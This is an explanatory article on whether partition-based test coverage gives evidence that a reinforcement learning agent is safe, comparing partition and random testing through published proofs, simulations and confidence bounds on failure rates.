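# Partition-based test coverage as evidence that a reinforcement learning agent is safe

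## What it means to cover an agent's state space

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error for tasks such as playing games, controlling robots and driving cars. A program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The learned behaviour is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, which engineers cannot read as a list of rules, so developers rely heavily on testing. They cannot test every situation the program might meet, so they commonly divide the situations into regions, try to run at least one test in each, and report the share of regions reached as *coverage*.

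When a tester finds nothing wrong, a high coverage figure looks like evidence of safety because the tester seems to have looked everywhere. The strength of that evidence depends on what "everywhere" means, and people who test RL agents use "coverage" for several different things.

### Agents, episodes and tests

The trained program is the *agent*. At every step, it observes the *state* of its environment, such as a spacecraft's height and speed, and takes an action. The agent's *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. In *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for predicting which tests an agent will fail, an episode ends when the agent completes the task, fails, or runs out of time. The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function,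 and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) describe a test in which the tester sets the environment to an initial state, lets the agent act until the run ends, and passes the final state to a *test oracle*, the rule that decides between pass and fail. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) instead give the oracle the whole *trajectory*, the record of states, actions and rewards. This is the safer choice if an agent can do something dangerous and then recover before the run ends.

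In many simulators, chance can make the same starting state lead to different runs. Betten and colleagues therefore define a test case as a starting state paired with a key that fixes every random number the simulator will draw. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) left the randomness in when they tested agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. They ran each safety test ten times and reported the share of runs that failed.

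The oracle's results may not match the reward. Across their agents, Tappler and colleagues found a correlation of −0.7 between average reward and the frequency of failed safety tests, so agents with higher average reward tended to be safer. But among the agents with little training, the safest one earned the least reward.

A failed test counts against the agent only if some sequence of actions would have passed, so Betten and colleagues keep a test only when at least one of several policies has passed it. A result also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Xu and colleagues took 4,547 test situations from the training log of an agent that parks a car and ran them again on the finished agent. The result changed in 91 of them, with 71 going from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail.

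### Starts, visited states and trajectories

A *partition* divides a set into regions, called *cells*, that do not overlap and together make up the whole set. Older papers call a cell a "subdomain" or "class". Coverage is the share of cells in which the tester has run at least one test. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, point out that testers use such percentages both to measure how thorough the testing was and to decide when to stop, and that the percentage does not depend on whether the outputs were correct. An agent that crashes in every cell can have the same 100% coverage as one that never crashes, so any argument for safety also needs the test results.

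The simplest approach is to divide the set of *starting configurations* into cells. In the parking task of Xu and colleagues, a configuration is a list of 24 numbers that encode the target slot, the car's initial position and heading, and which slots other cars occupy. For a simulated humanoid that must stay upright, it is the 47 numbers of the initial joint state. Each test then lies in exactly one cell, which the tester knows before the run begins, and produces one verdict.

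Covering every cell is difficult because there can be so many. Dividing each of 24 numbers into just two ranges gives up to $2^{24}$ cells, or about 16.8 million, and doing the same with 47 numbers gives up to about 140 trillion. Someone also has to choose the outer limits of the set. The humanoid's starting joints vary only within 0.03 of a reference pose, so covering that small box completely would still leave every other starting posture untried.

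Other testers divide the states that the agent visits during an episode. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which presents the testing tool CureFuzz, cuts each dimension of the environment's state into a fixed number of bins and uses the resulting grid to compute state coverage. A single episode can pass through many cells of such a grid. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists several related measures, including the share of all state-action pairs that the tests exercise and a version that looks at only one or a few dimensions at a time. Taking dimensions in pairs keeps the number of cells manageable. If a state has 24 dimensions with two ranges each, the pairs give 1,104 cells, compared with 16.8 million in the full grid. These cells no longer form a partition, because each state lies in one cell for every pair of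 dimensions. For agents built on language models, the state includes the text of the conversation, which makes the set of states infinite, so *AgentAssay* (2026) maps it onto a finite set of abstract states before counting.

A tester can also divide *whole trajectories* by what happened in them. Betten and colleagues compute two measures on the trajectories from each test, lay a grid over those measures, and keep the hardest test in each cell. Xu and colleagues sort failed runs into clusters of similar behaviour, and repeat the sorting with 2 to 40 clusters because there is no natural number to choose. Dividing trajectories means the tester has to run a test to learn which cell it belongs to. The cell also depends on the agent, so the same starting point may lead to a different cell after retraining. It is often unclear how many of the cells can be reached at all, so the coverage percentage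 has no firm denominator.

### Why a visited cell is not a tested cell

Suppose an episode passes through forty cells of a state grid and ends well. A visited-state measure counts all forty cells as covered, but the oracle returned only one verdict, for the whole run. For each cell, the tester knows only that the agent went on to succeed from one point inside it, after reaching that point by one path and with one sequence of random outcomes.

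Passing through a state is as good as starting there if the recorded state contains everything that matters and the agent has no memory, because the Markov assumption then makes the past irrelevant. Grids rarely record everything that matters. For example, a grid over a spacecraft's position that leaves out its speed puts a slow descent and a fatal one in the same cell. Tappler and colleagues suggest merging states that differ only in elapsed time to speed up their search for test situations. That is sensible for a search, but in a game with a time limit it groups an agent with minutes left with one that has seconds left. If an agent has internal memory, its behavior also depends on the past in a way that no grid over the environment's state can capture.

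An agent's mistake in one cell may lead to a failure that appears only several cells later. Tappler and colleagues define a *bad state* as one from which every policy ends in an unsafe state with probability 1, and a *boundary state* as one that is not yet bad but has some action that can lead to a bad state. A character in mid-air above a pit too wide to clear is in a bad state, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. By the time the oracle detects the fall, the agent made the decisive mistake several cells earlier. Marking only the last cell as failing would therefore misplace the mistake, and marking every cell on the route would include many in which the agent did nothing wrong. To avoid assigning a later outcome to earlier states, Xu and colleagues attach the pass or fail label only to the last step of an episode when they train their failure predictor.

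The same delay affects passing tests. A cell that the agent enters just before the time limit counts as visited, even though the run stops before any consequence can appear. Tappler and colleagues therefore require a test to run for considerably more steps than the shortest path to an unsafe state; they used 40. Their results also suggest that testing one state can miss failures in neighbouring states. They first started the agent exactly at boundary states, then slightly before and after them. The shifted starts exposed safety violations around two of the boundary states that the original starts had missed.

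### One test per cell

The hope that a single test could stand for a whole region is older than RL. In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, replied with a theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors. The theorem requires the tester's rule for selecting test sets to have two properties. As Zhu and colleagues explain them, a rule is *reliable* if a program that passes one of the test sets it allows passes them all, and *valid* if, for every error in the program, at least one allowed test set can reveal it. If a rule has both properties, passing one allowed test set shows that the program has no errors, because a program with an error would fail at least one allowed set and therefore all of them.

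Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, applied the idea to single regions. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, restate their "revealing" subdomain as a *homogeneous* cell, the term used here, meaning one where the program either succeeds on every input or fails on every input. If every cell is homogeneous, one test per cell is enough. When a partition has a hundred cells and all hundred tests pass, the program succeeds on every input.

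It is hard to know whether the cells are homogeneous. Researchers soon established that no computable rule can guarantee both reliability and validity for programs in general. Hamlet and Taylor add that one can always draw a perfect partition for a fault once it is known, which they compare to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it. If a cell passes its test and a failure from the same cell later occurs in use, one can always say, correctly, that the cell was too coarse, but this doesn't help the person who has to choose the cells beforehand.

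There are specific reasons to doubt that an RL agent will either pass on every input in a cell or fail on every one. A *failure region* here is a connected set of inputs on which the agent fails. (*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) uses the same phrase for the set of failures that one repair removes, which may be scattered.) There is no particular reason for evenly spaced grid lines to follow the edge of such a region, and every cell that the edge crosses is mixed, with both passes and failures. Halving the cell width shrinks the mixed area, but it multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 16.8 million in 24. Randomness is a worse problem, because if the same start sometimes passes and sometimes fails, even the finest partition of the starts has mixed cells unless the tester treats the random key as part of the input.

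### Finding failures and gaining confidence

When cells are not homogeneous, the value of a passed test depends on the tester's goal, and Frankl and colleagues distinguish two. In *debug testing*, the tester looks for failures so that developers can remove them, and picks inputs that seem likely to cause them. In *operational testing*, the tester wants to know how reliable the system already is, and so draws inputs with the frequencies they will have in use. Those frequencies are the *operational profile*, a probability distribution over the situations the system will meet. If $Q(t)$ is the probability of situation $t$, the *failure rate* in use is the sum of $Q(t)$ over all situations in which the system fails.

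*Random testing* means drawing tests independently from the whole input space, ignoring any partition. The term is broader than operational testing because the draws can follow any distribution, often a uniform one. Only draws from the operational profile directly estimate the failure rate in use. Frankl and colleagues note that with any other selection, the chance of hitting a failure during testing need not be related to the chance of one in operation.

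A set of tests can be very good for finding failures but poor for gaining confidence, or the reverse. A tester who suspects that a parking agent struggles with tight slots can look for failures by testing tight slots. Any failure found there is useful, whatever the operational profile. If all the tests pass, the tester has learned something about tight slots but little about ordinary parking. Hamlet and Taylor class most coverage rules as attempts to gain confidence, because the rules are meant to leave nothing out. To claim that an agent is safe is also to claim confidence that few failures remain and that they are rare in use.

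Partitions can still be useful for safety. Frankl and colleagues weigh failures only by how often they occur, not by how severe they are. A catastrophic failure can be so rare in the operational profile that random draws would almost never produce it, and Hamlet and Taylor hold that the only way to test for such failures is with a partition designed to find them. Such a partition helps the tester look for failures, but if the tests find none, the tester still has to ask how likely that result would be if the failures were present.

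### A lander with a hundred cells

In an invented example, a spacecraft lander begins each descent with some sideways speed and some tilt. A 10 by 10 grid over these two variables gives 100 equal cells. The tester draws one start uniformly from each cell and runs it in a deterministic simulator. The lander crashes from 0.5% of all possible starts, but the tester doesn't know this. All starts are equally likely in use, so the lander will crash in one descent out of 200 on average.

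Coverage is 100% in every such campaign. If the lander crashes from a share $\theta_i$ of the starts in cell $i$, the chance that the whole campaign passes is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{100}(1-\theta_i).$$

The shares $\theta_i$ always add up to 0.5, because their average is 0.005. How they are distributed changes the answer only moderately:

| Where the crashes lie | No crash seen, one test per cell | No crash seen, two tests per cell |
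|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 100 cells | 61% ($0.995^{100}$) | 37% |
| In a quarter of each of two cells | 56% | 32% |
| In half of one cell | 50% | 25% |

Every other arrangement falls between the even spread and the single half-filled cell. So a lander that crashes once in 200 descents reaches full coverage without a crash at least half the time. A flawless lander always would, so this result is at most twice as likely from a flawless lander as from this one. Testing each cell a second time makes the evidence noticeably stronger but doesn't change the coverage figure.

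A different operational profile can make the lander crash much more often without making the tests any more likely to fail. If starts that lead to a crash fill half of one cell, and one descent in five in real use begins in that cell, with all starts inside it equally likely, the lander crashes in 10% of its descents. There is still a 50% chance that all hundred tests pass.

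## Proofs and simulations comparing partition testing with random testing

If the lander's tester had ignored the grid and drawn all hundred starts at random from the whole space, the chance of seeing no crash would have been 61% ($0.995^{100}$), wherever the crashes lay. With one test per cell, that chance was between 50% and 61%, so the grid helped only a little.

Software researchers have argued since the late 1970s about whether partition testing can do better than random testing. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to two books. Thayer, Lipow and Nelson recommended random testing in 1978 for the final testing of a program, and a year later Myers called it "probably the poorest" way to design tests. Later simulations and proofs show fairly precisely when a partition helps, but they concern ordinary programs, and an RL agent breaks several of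 their assumptions.

### The chance of at least one failure

Most of this work compares testing methods by the chance that $n$ tests produce at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues point out that this is a sensible way to judge a rule for when to stop testing, because the method most likely to find a failure gives the most reassurance when it finds none. It is a poorer guide to how reliable the program will be after repairs, since a method can be good at finding failures that rarely matter in use.

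If the program fails on a share $\theta$ of all inputs, each random test passes with probability $1-\theta$, and $n$ independent tests find at least one failure with probability

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-\theta)^n.$$

For partition testing, let cell $i$ have failure rate $\theta_i$ and receive $n_i$ tests, with the $n_i$ adding up to $n$. Then

$$P_{\text{partition}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}.$$

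The lander calculation used this formula with $n_i=1$. If $p_i$ is the probability that a random test falls in cell $i$, the overall failure rate is $\theta=\sum_i p_i\theta_i$, which relates the two formulas. Both formulas require independent tests, and the partition formula also requires non-overlapping cells and random draws within each cell.

When every failure rate is small, the probabilities that random testing and partition testing find at least one failure are close to the expected numbers of failures, $n\theta$ and $\sum_i n_i\theta_i$ respectively. Partition testing can therefore have a large advantage only if it puts a disproportionate share of the tests in cells where failures are dense, or if the partition isolates a cell where almost every test fails.

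### Simulations

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared the methods on simulated programs with 25 or 50 cells and one test per cell. According to Hamlet and Taylor, who repeated the work, the 1984 study drew cell sizes from a uniform distribution. Each cell had a 2% chance of failing on more than 98% of its inputs, and otherwise failed on less than 4.9% of them. This was meant to favor partition testing, since most cells were nearly homogeneous, but partition testing found a failure only slightly more often than random testing. In one case 32 random tests did as well as 25 partitioned ones, so random testing would be less work if drawing up the partition took more effort than running seven extra tests.

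The set-up explains much of this. A cell's size was unrelated to its failure rate, so on average both methods hit the same number of failing inputs. Partition testing gained only because it spread its hits out. It tested a bad cell once in every campaign, whereas random testing might test that cell three times in one campaign and miss it in the next.

Hamlet and Taylor suspected that the result depended on the particular numbers, so they varied the share of bad cells, the failure rates, the number of cells and the number of tests per cell. Partition testing always did better, but random testing was at least 80% as effective throughout. This percentage somewhat understates the gap. In one setting, bad cells failed on at least 99% of their inputs and the others on at most 1%. Partition testing found a failure with probability 0.49 and random testing with probability 0.34, a ratio of 0.69, but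 the printed ratio is 0.85. The printed ratios seem to be averages of the ratios from individual trials. Most trials in this setting contained no bad cell, and in those the two methods perform almost equally.

They also worked out a simpler case by hand. Suppose there are $K$ equally likely cells with one test in each, and all the failures lie in one cell. Partition testing then finds a failure with probability $K\theta$, and random testing finds one with probability $1-(1-\theta)^K$. The gap is widest when $K\theta=1$, so that every input in the bad cell fails. Partition testing is then certain to find a failure, while random testing finds one with probability $1-(1-1/K)^K$, which approaches $1-1/e$, or about 0.63, as $K$ grows.

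When failures are rare, reaching that limit takes many cells. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, random testing is 96% as effective as partition testing with 10 cells and 79% as effective with 50. At 1 in 1,000, it is still 98% as effective with 50 cells. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that the number of cells must be of the same order as $1/\theta$ before the partition makes a significant difference. For an agent that fails in one episode in a million, this would mean roughly a million cells, with a test in each.

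The gap grew when they made cells with high failure rates tend to be small, so that random tests seldom landed in them. With no relation between cell size and failure rate, partition testing found a failure with probability 0.68 and random testing with probability 0.58. With a strong relation, the figures were 0.71 and 0.48. Making the cells less homogeneous mattered less. When they let the failure rates of the bad cells range from 0.2 to 1 instead of from 0.9 to 1, partition testing lost at most 22% of its effectiveness.

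Hamlet and Taylor concluded from this that testers should build cells around the parts of a program that are likely to fail, which they called "suspicion testing". Such a part might be a routine that was written by the least experienced programmer, failed an inspection, was involved in a late design change, or makes somebody on the team uneasy. For an RL agent, this would mean concentrating tests on tasks that are hard for it. But they added that small, failure-prone cells are the wrong ones for gaining confidence from passed tests. The advice also counts against an evenly spaced grid, which isn't based on any suspicion about where the agent might fail.

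### Good and bad divisions of the same tests

Simulations report averages, which can hide test campaigns in which partition testing does much worse than random testing. In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) studied the formulas directly and found that partition testing can be better than, equal to, or worse than random testing.

Partition testing does best when some cell contains only failing inputs, because one test there is certain to fail. More generally, its probability of finding a failure is at least the largest failure rate $\theta_i$ of any cell, because every cell gets a test. It does poorly when the failures lie in a large cell that receives few tests.

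For example, a program might have 1,000 possible inputs and fail on 10 of them. The tester can run 10 tests and has partitioned the inputs into a cell of 900 and a cell of 100. Random testing finds a failure with probability $1-0.99^{10}=0.0956$. The table shows the results of splitting the tests equally between the cells, and of splitting them 9 to 1, in proportion to the cells' sizes.

| Division of the 10 tests | All failures in the cell of 900 | All failures in the cell of 100 | Failures spread evenly (9 and 1) |
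|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring the cells | 0.0956 | 0.0956 | 0.0956 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.054 | 0.41 | 0.0956 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.0957 | 0.100 | 0.0956 |

If all the failures are in the small cell, the equal split more than quadruples the chance of finding one, because half of the tests go to a cell with a failure rate of 10%. If they are all in the large cell, the same split nearly halves the chance, even though coverage is 100% in both cases.

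Partition testing can do much worse than this. Suppose the tester splits the same 1,000 inputs into nine cells of one passing input each and a tenth cell with the remaining 991 inputs, including all ten failures. One test per cell then finds a failure with probability 10/991, or about 0.010, which is less than a ninth of the chance with random testing. Nobody would choose these cells deliberately, but a tester makes the same mistake by writing many narrow cells for well-understood situations and a single cell for "everything else".

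Weyuker and Jeng also showed that if all cells have the same size and receive the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. The lander's grid met this condition, so no arrangement of crashes could have made partition testing less likely than random testing to find one.

### Proportional sampling

Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, proved that partition testing does at least as well as random testing whenever the number of tests in each cell is proportional to the cell's size. Their result removed the restriction to cells of equal size, which natural partitions rarely have.

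A short proof uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Proportional sampling means $n_i=np_i$, so the chance that all tests pass is

$$\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{np_i}=\left[\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{p_i}\right]^n.$$

The expression in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the cells' pass rates. It can't exceed their weighted arithmetic mean, which is $\sum_i p_i(1-\theta_i)=1-\theta$. The chance that every test passes is therefore at most $(1-\theta)^n$, the value for random testing, and equals it only when all cells have the same failure rate. Weyuker and Jeng's condition is the special case in which every $p_i$ is $1/k$.

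In a later proof, which Chen and colleagues summarise, Chen and Yu showed that no other allocation gives this guarantee for every program. For example, if failures are rare, they might all lie in a cell that gets less than its proportional share of the tests, and random testing would then be more likely to find one.

The guarantee is useful, but the possible gain is limited. Under proportional sampling the expected number of failures is $n\theta$, the same as in random testing, so the chance of finding at least one can't exceed the smaller of $n\theta$ and 1. Random testing finds at least one with probability at least $1-e^{-n\theta}$, so it is always at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, as effective as proportional partition testing, however the tester draws the cells. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the 9 and 1 split could raise the chance of finding a failure from 0.0956 to at most 0.100.

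As evidence of safety, a proportional campaign with no failures is at least as good as the same number of random tests with no failures, and usually not much better. The number of tests matters far more than the number of cells they cover.

Exact proportions are often impossible because tests come in whole numbers. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, give the example of 10 tests for cells of size 64 and 36, where the exact shares would be 6.4 and 3.6. Chen and colleagues describe a rule that gives every cell one test, then repeatedly adds a test to the cell with the fewest tests relative to its size. In this example, the rule allocates 6 tests to the larger cell and 4 to the smaller. Rounding removes the strict guarantee, but they expect any loss to be small if the allocation stays close to proportional.

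The most extreme version of this idea divides the input space into as many equal cells as there are tests and draws one test from each. Chen and colleagues report a trial of this method on published programs with deliberately inserted errors. It was on average about 7.5% more effective than random testing, with results ranging from a 27% improvement to no significant difference. The average improvement is well below the theoretical maximum.

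A tester who knows something about where failures are likely can do better than proportional sampling. Moving one test from a cell with failure rate $\theta_b$ to one with a higher rate $\theta_a$ multiplies the chance that every test passes by $(1-\theta_a)/(1-\theta_b)$, which is less than 1. Chan and colleagues use this step to compare allocations over the same cells. The tester needs only the order of the failure rates, not their values, and could estimate it from past failures or from the complexity of each function. They also explain why testers shouldn't put every test in the cell with the highest failure rate, since those tests would miss any failures with other causes in other cells.

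### Uncertain failure rates

The proofs so far treat the failure rates as fixed but unknown numbers. In *Partition testing vs. random testing*, Gutjahr (1999) argues that this biases the comparison towards random testing. He models the failure rates as random variables to represent the tester's uncertainty before testing starts. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing is at least as good as random testing on average, and can be up to $k$ times as likely to find a failure, where $k$ is the number of cells.

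The argument is simplest with one test in each cell. Let every $\theta_i$ have mean $\mu$. Because the rates are independent, partition testing finds a failure with average probability $1-(1-\mu)^k$. For random testing, the average is that of $1-(1-\theta)^k$, where the overall rate $\theta$ is uncertain. This curve flattens as $\theta$ rises, so unusually high failure rates raise the average less than unusually low ones reduce it. The average for random testing is therefore at most $1-(1-\mu)^k$. It is also at least $\mu$, while the average for partition testing is at most $k\mu$, so the two averages differ by at most a factor of $k$.

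Partition testing can come close to that factor only if the cells differ enormously in size. Suppose there are ten cells, one of which contains 99.9% of all inputs, and each cell independently has a 1% chance of failing everywhere and otherwise never fails. Ten random tests will almost all land in the large cell, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a failure, compared with 9.6% for one test per cell. Nearly all of the extra detections are in the nine small cells, which together contain 0.1% of the inputs. Failures there hardly affect the overall failure rate, but they could matter a great deal if those cells contain the emergencies.

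Gutjahr's result assumes that the tester has no reason to expect a higher failure rate in one cell than in another, and that failures in one cell carry no information about failures in the others. When each cell gets several tests, equal expected failure rates alone do not guarantee the result. In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose there is a 90% chance that all ten failures are in the large cell and a 10% chance that they are all in the small one. Both cells then have an expected failure rate of 1%. Running five tests in each cell finds a failure with an average probability of 0.090, slightly below the 0.0956 of random testing.

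The independence assumption is doubtful for RL agents because the same network chooses the actions in every cell. A weakness such as poor control at high speed is likely to affect many neighbouring cells. If all the cells had the same failure rate, partition testing would have no advantage over random testing.

### Whether the guarantee is worth having

Simeon Ntafos, who ran the 1984 simulations with Duran, later criticized proportional sampling in a 1998 conference paper and returned to the subject in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (2001). Chen and colleagues set out the 1998 objections and answer each one.

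His main complaint is that proportional sampling makes partition testing, the stronger method, work more like random testing, the weaker one. Random testing already gives each cell its proportional share on average, and proportional sampling makes that share exact. The example with 1,000 inputs largely supports him. Moving from a 5 and 5 split to a 9 and 1 split removes the risk that the probability of detecting a failure falls to 0.054, but also the chance that it reaches 0.41. A tester with good reason to suspect the small cell would be foolish to make that trade.

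Chen and colleagues reply that they never called proportional sampling the best method. They recommend it to testers who don't know where the failures are and for whom an ineffective set of tests would have serious consequences. They also point out that partition testing guarantees a test in every cell, including cells so small that random tests would almost certainly miss them. However, a cell that small gets only one test, which is weak evidence about the cell unless it is close to homogeneous.

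Ntafos also objected that exact proportions can require a very large number of tests when some cells are tiny. In one of his simulations, raising the number of tests from 100 to 4,000 increased the chance of finding a failure only from 93% to 99.95%. Chen and colleagues answer that testers can approximate the proportions, and that the gap between 93% and 99.95% may be a matter of life and death in a safety-critical system. The chance of finding no failure drops from 7% to 0.05%, a factor of 140. But most of that improvement came from running more tests, and proportional and random testing differed only slightly in most of the cases Ntafos simulated.

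### The cost of choosing each test

All these comparisons give both methods the same number of tests. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2014) gives them the same amount of time instead. Choosing a test for a particular cell can take time, for example to analyse the program's code, and a random tester could use that time to run more tests.

They compare random testing with an ideal systematic tester who knows a partition of the inputs into homogeneous cells, where the inputs in each cell either all pass or all fail. One passed test therefore clears a whole cell. The systematic tester picks an untested cell at random each time. A systematic test takes $c$ units of time and a random test takes one. The goal is to clear a share $x$ of all inputs as quickly as possible.

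With 100 equal cells and $c=2$, the systematic tester has cleared 40% of the inputs after 80 units of time, while the random tester has cleared 55% on average. The random tester then slows down because more of its tests land in cells that are already clear. Both have cleared about 80% after 160 units, and the systematic tester is ahead from then on.

For any sizes of cells, Böhme and Paul show that random testing is faster on average if

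$$c>\frac{1}{e\,x(1-x)}.$$

The bound comes from comparing the times the two methods need. After $n$ random tests, a cell that holds a share $p$ of the inputs is still untested with probability $(1-p)^n$, so it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected uncleared share. This is at most $1/(en)$ for any $p$. With $k$ cells, the expected uncleared share is at most $k/(en)$, so random testing reaches its goal by time $k/(e(1-x))$ at the latest. The systematic tester needs $cxk$ units.

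For $x=90\%$ the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds to be worthwhile. The limit depends on the sizes of the cells, and with equal cells it is about 2.6. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015), a longer version of the work, Böhme and Paul ran 24,000 simulations and found that systematic testing was worthwhile even with much slower tests when there were a few huge cells and very many tiny ones. They also propose starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones when the random tests stop reaching new cells quickly enough.

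This is weaker evidence against partitions in safety work than it first appears. An agent can still fail on one input in ten after 90% of the inputs have been cleared. At 99.9999%, the general limit on $c$ rises to about 370,000, and even with equal cells it is about 14. The systematic tester also knows which inputs are clear, while a random tester at the same level can't tell without knowing the cells.

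Analysis time also matters less for a simple grid over an RL agent's starting configurations. Drawing a start from a chosen cell takes almost no time compared with simulating an episode, so $c$ is close to 1. But the systematic tester was ideal because its cells were assumed to be homogeneous, and nobody can supply such cells.

### Applying the results to an RL agent

Most of this work models a program as a function that always gives the same result for the same input. Frankl and colleagues fit interactive programs into this model by treating a whole sequence of inputs from a standard reset state as one input. An RL episode fits in the same way if the input includes the random key.

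If the tester does not fix the randomness, the two formulas still hold as long as the runs are independent. The failure rate $\theta_i$ then becomes the probability that an episode from a random start in cell $i$ fails. Böhme and Paul's argument fails, because one passed run no longer shows that a cell is free of failures. If failures come mainly from chance events during the episode, such as a gust of wind, every cell has about the same failure rate, and proportional sampling does no better than random testing, however fine the grid.

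Repeated tests matter much less. The formulas allow the same input to be chosen twice, which testers would normally avoid. *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* (Leung, Tse and colleagues, 2000) calculates the effect of avoiding repeats. In the example with 1,000 inputs, it raises the chance for random testing from 0.0956 to 0.0960. With continuous starting states, exact repeats practically never occur.

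Partitions of visited states pose a more serious problem. The formulas apply only when the tester can decide how many independent tests each cell receives, but an agent's actions determine which cells it visits. Each episode also gives only one verdict, so $n$ must be the number of episodes. Counting every visited cell as a test would greatly exaggerate the chance of having found a failure.

When a partition divides whole trajectories, someone who draws starts at random and later sorts the runs into cells has done random testing. The chance of having found a failure is $1-(1-\theta)^n$, however many cells the runs fill. The sorting can still be useful for describing what happened.

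Even when the tester can choose the cells, there may be far too many to test each one. Partition testing, as these proofs define it, requires at least one test per cell, and even the coarse grid for the parking agent had 16.8 million cells. Suppose the cells are equally likely and the tester can run 10,000 tests. Only about three pairs of 10,000 random starts would share a cell, so forcing every test into a different cell would change almost nothing. Choosing starts for coverage would then be practically the same as random testing, unless the tester had some reason to prefer certain cells.

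The last assumption is that a cell's size is the number of inputs in it. Chen and colleagues measure size this way and draw tests uniformly. They defend this by noting that the operational profile is often unknown for a new product, changes over time and differs between users. But a claim about failures in use depends on that profile, so for such a claim a cell's size must be the probability that an episode begins there.

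In the lander example where half of one cell leads to a crash and one descent in five begins in that cell, one test per cell had a 50% chance of missing the problem. If the tester knows the profile and runs 25 tests in that cell and one in each of the other 99, roughly matching the proportions in use, the chance of missing it falls to $0.5^{25}$, or about 1 in 34 million. Drawing 124 starts at random from the same profile, without a grid, would reduce it to about 2 in a million.

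## What passed tests say about the probability of failure

The calculations so far started from a known failure rate and gave the chance that a set of tests would catch a failure. Whoever approves an agent knows that the tests passed and has to estimate the failure rate.

### The bound for random tests

Suppose a tester draws $n$ tests independently from the operational profile and the agent passes all of them. With a failure rate of $\theta$, this happens with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. The tester chooses a small number $\alpha$, such as 0.05, and rules out every failure rate that would make a clean result less likely than $\alpha$. The rates that remain satisfy

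$$\theta\le 1-\alpha^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

This is an upper bound with confidence $1-\alpha$. It is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence and $4.6/n$ at 99%.

Hamlet and Taylor use this calculation to compare two test campaigns. A program must pass about 4.6 million random tests to give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million runs. The other campaign runs one test in each of 100 cells, which they treat as about as good as 100 random tests. If all of them pass, the tester can have high confidence (98% by the formula) only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. They add that no clever choice of cells can make up for such a large difference.

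A 95% upper bound on the failure rate means that any agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the tested agent's failure rate is below the bound. To give a probability for that agent, the tester needs a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what they believed about the failure rate before testing.

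The two approaches often require nearly the same number of passed tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor's protection software that had to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Like RL testers, the operator had a simulator that could produce realistic demands. For 99% confidence, the formula above requires 4,603 passes, while a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, requires 4,602.

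The uniform prior also gives the probability that the next $m$ tests all pass after $n$ passes, which is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 4,602 passes, the software has only an even chance of handling another 4,603 demands without failure.

### Spreading the passes over cells

Now suppose that cell $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of operational use, and that the agent has passed $n_i$ tests there, drawn at random from the use within that cell. The tester again rules out every combination of failure rates $\theta_i$ that makes a clean result less likely than $\alpha$. The bound is the highest overall rate among the combinations that remain:

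$$U=\max\Big\{\sum_i p_i\theta_i \;:\; \prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}\ge\alpha\Big\}.$$

Under proportional sampling, $n_i=np_i$, and the product is at most $(1-\theta)^n$ by the inequality used earlier to prove Chen and Yu's guarantee. Every remaining combination therefore has $(1-\theta)^n\ge\alpha$, so $\theta$ is at most $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, the same bound as for random testing.

No other allocation of the same $n$ tests can lower the bound. If every cell had the failure rate $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, all the tests would pass with probability $\alpha$ however the tester divided them, so the tester can never rule that case out. When the allocation is not proportional, some cell has a smaller share of the tests than of use. Shifting failures into that cell from better-tested ones would raise the overall failure rate without making it less likely that all the tests pass, so the bound is higher.

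The bound on the failure rate can be much worse when use is uneven. Suppose the agent passes one test in each of 100 cells, where one busy cell accounts for half of all use and the other 99 share the rest equally. At 95% confidence, one pass in the busy cell rules out only failure rates above 95% there, so the agent could still fail in $0.5\times0.95=47.5\%$ of all episodes. The table shows how the bound falls as the agent passes more tests in the busy cell, with one pass in each of the others.

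| Passes in the busy cell | Total passes | 95% bound on the failure rate | Bound for the same total drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 47.5% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 109 | 12.9% | 2.7% |
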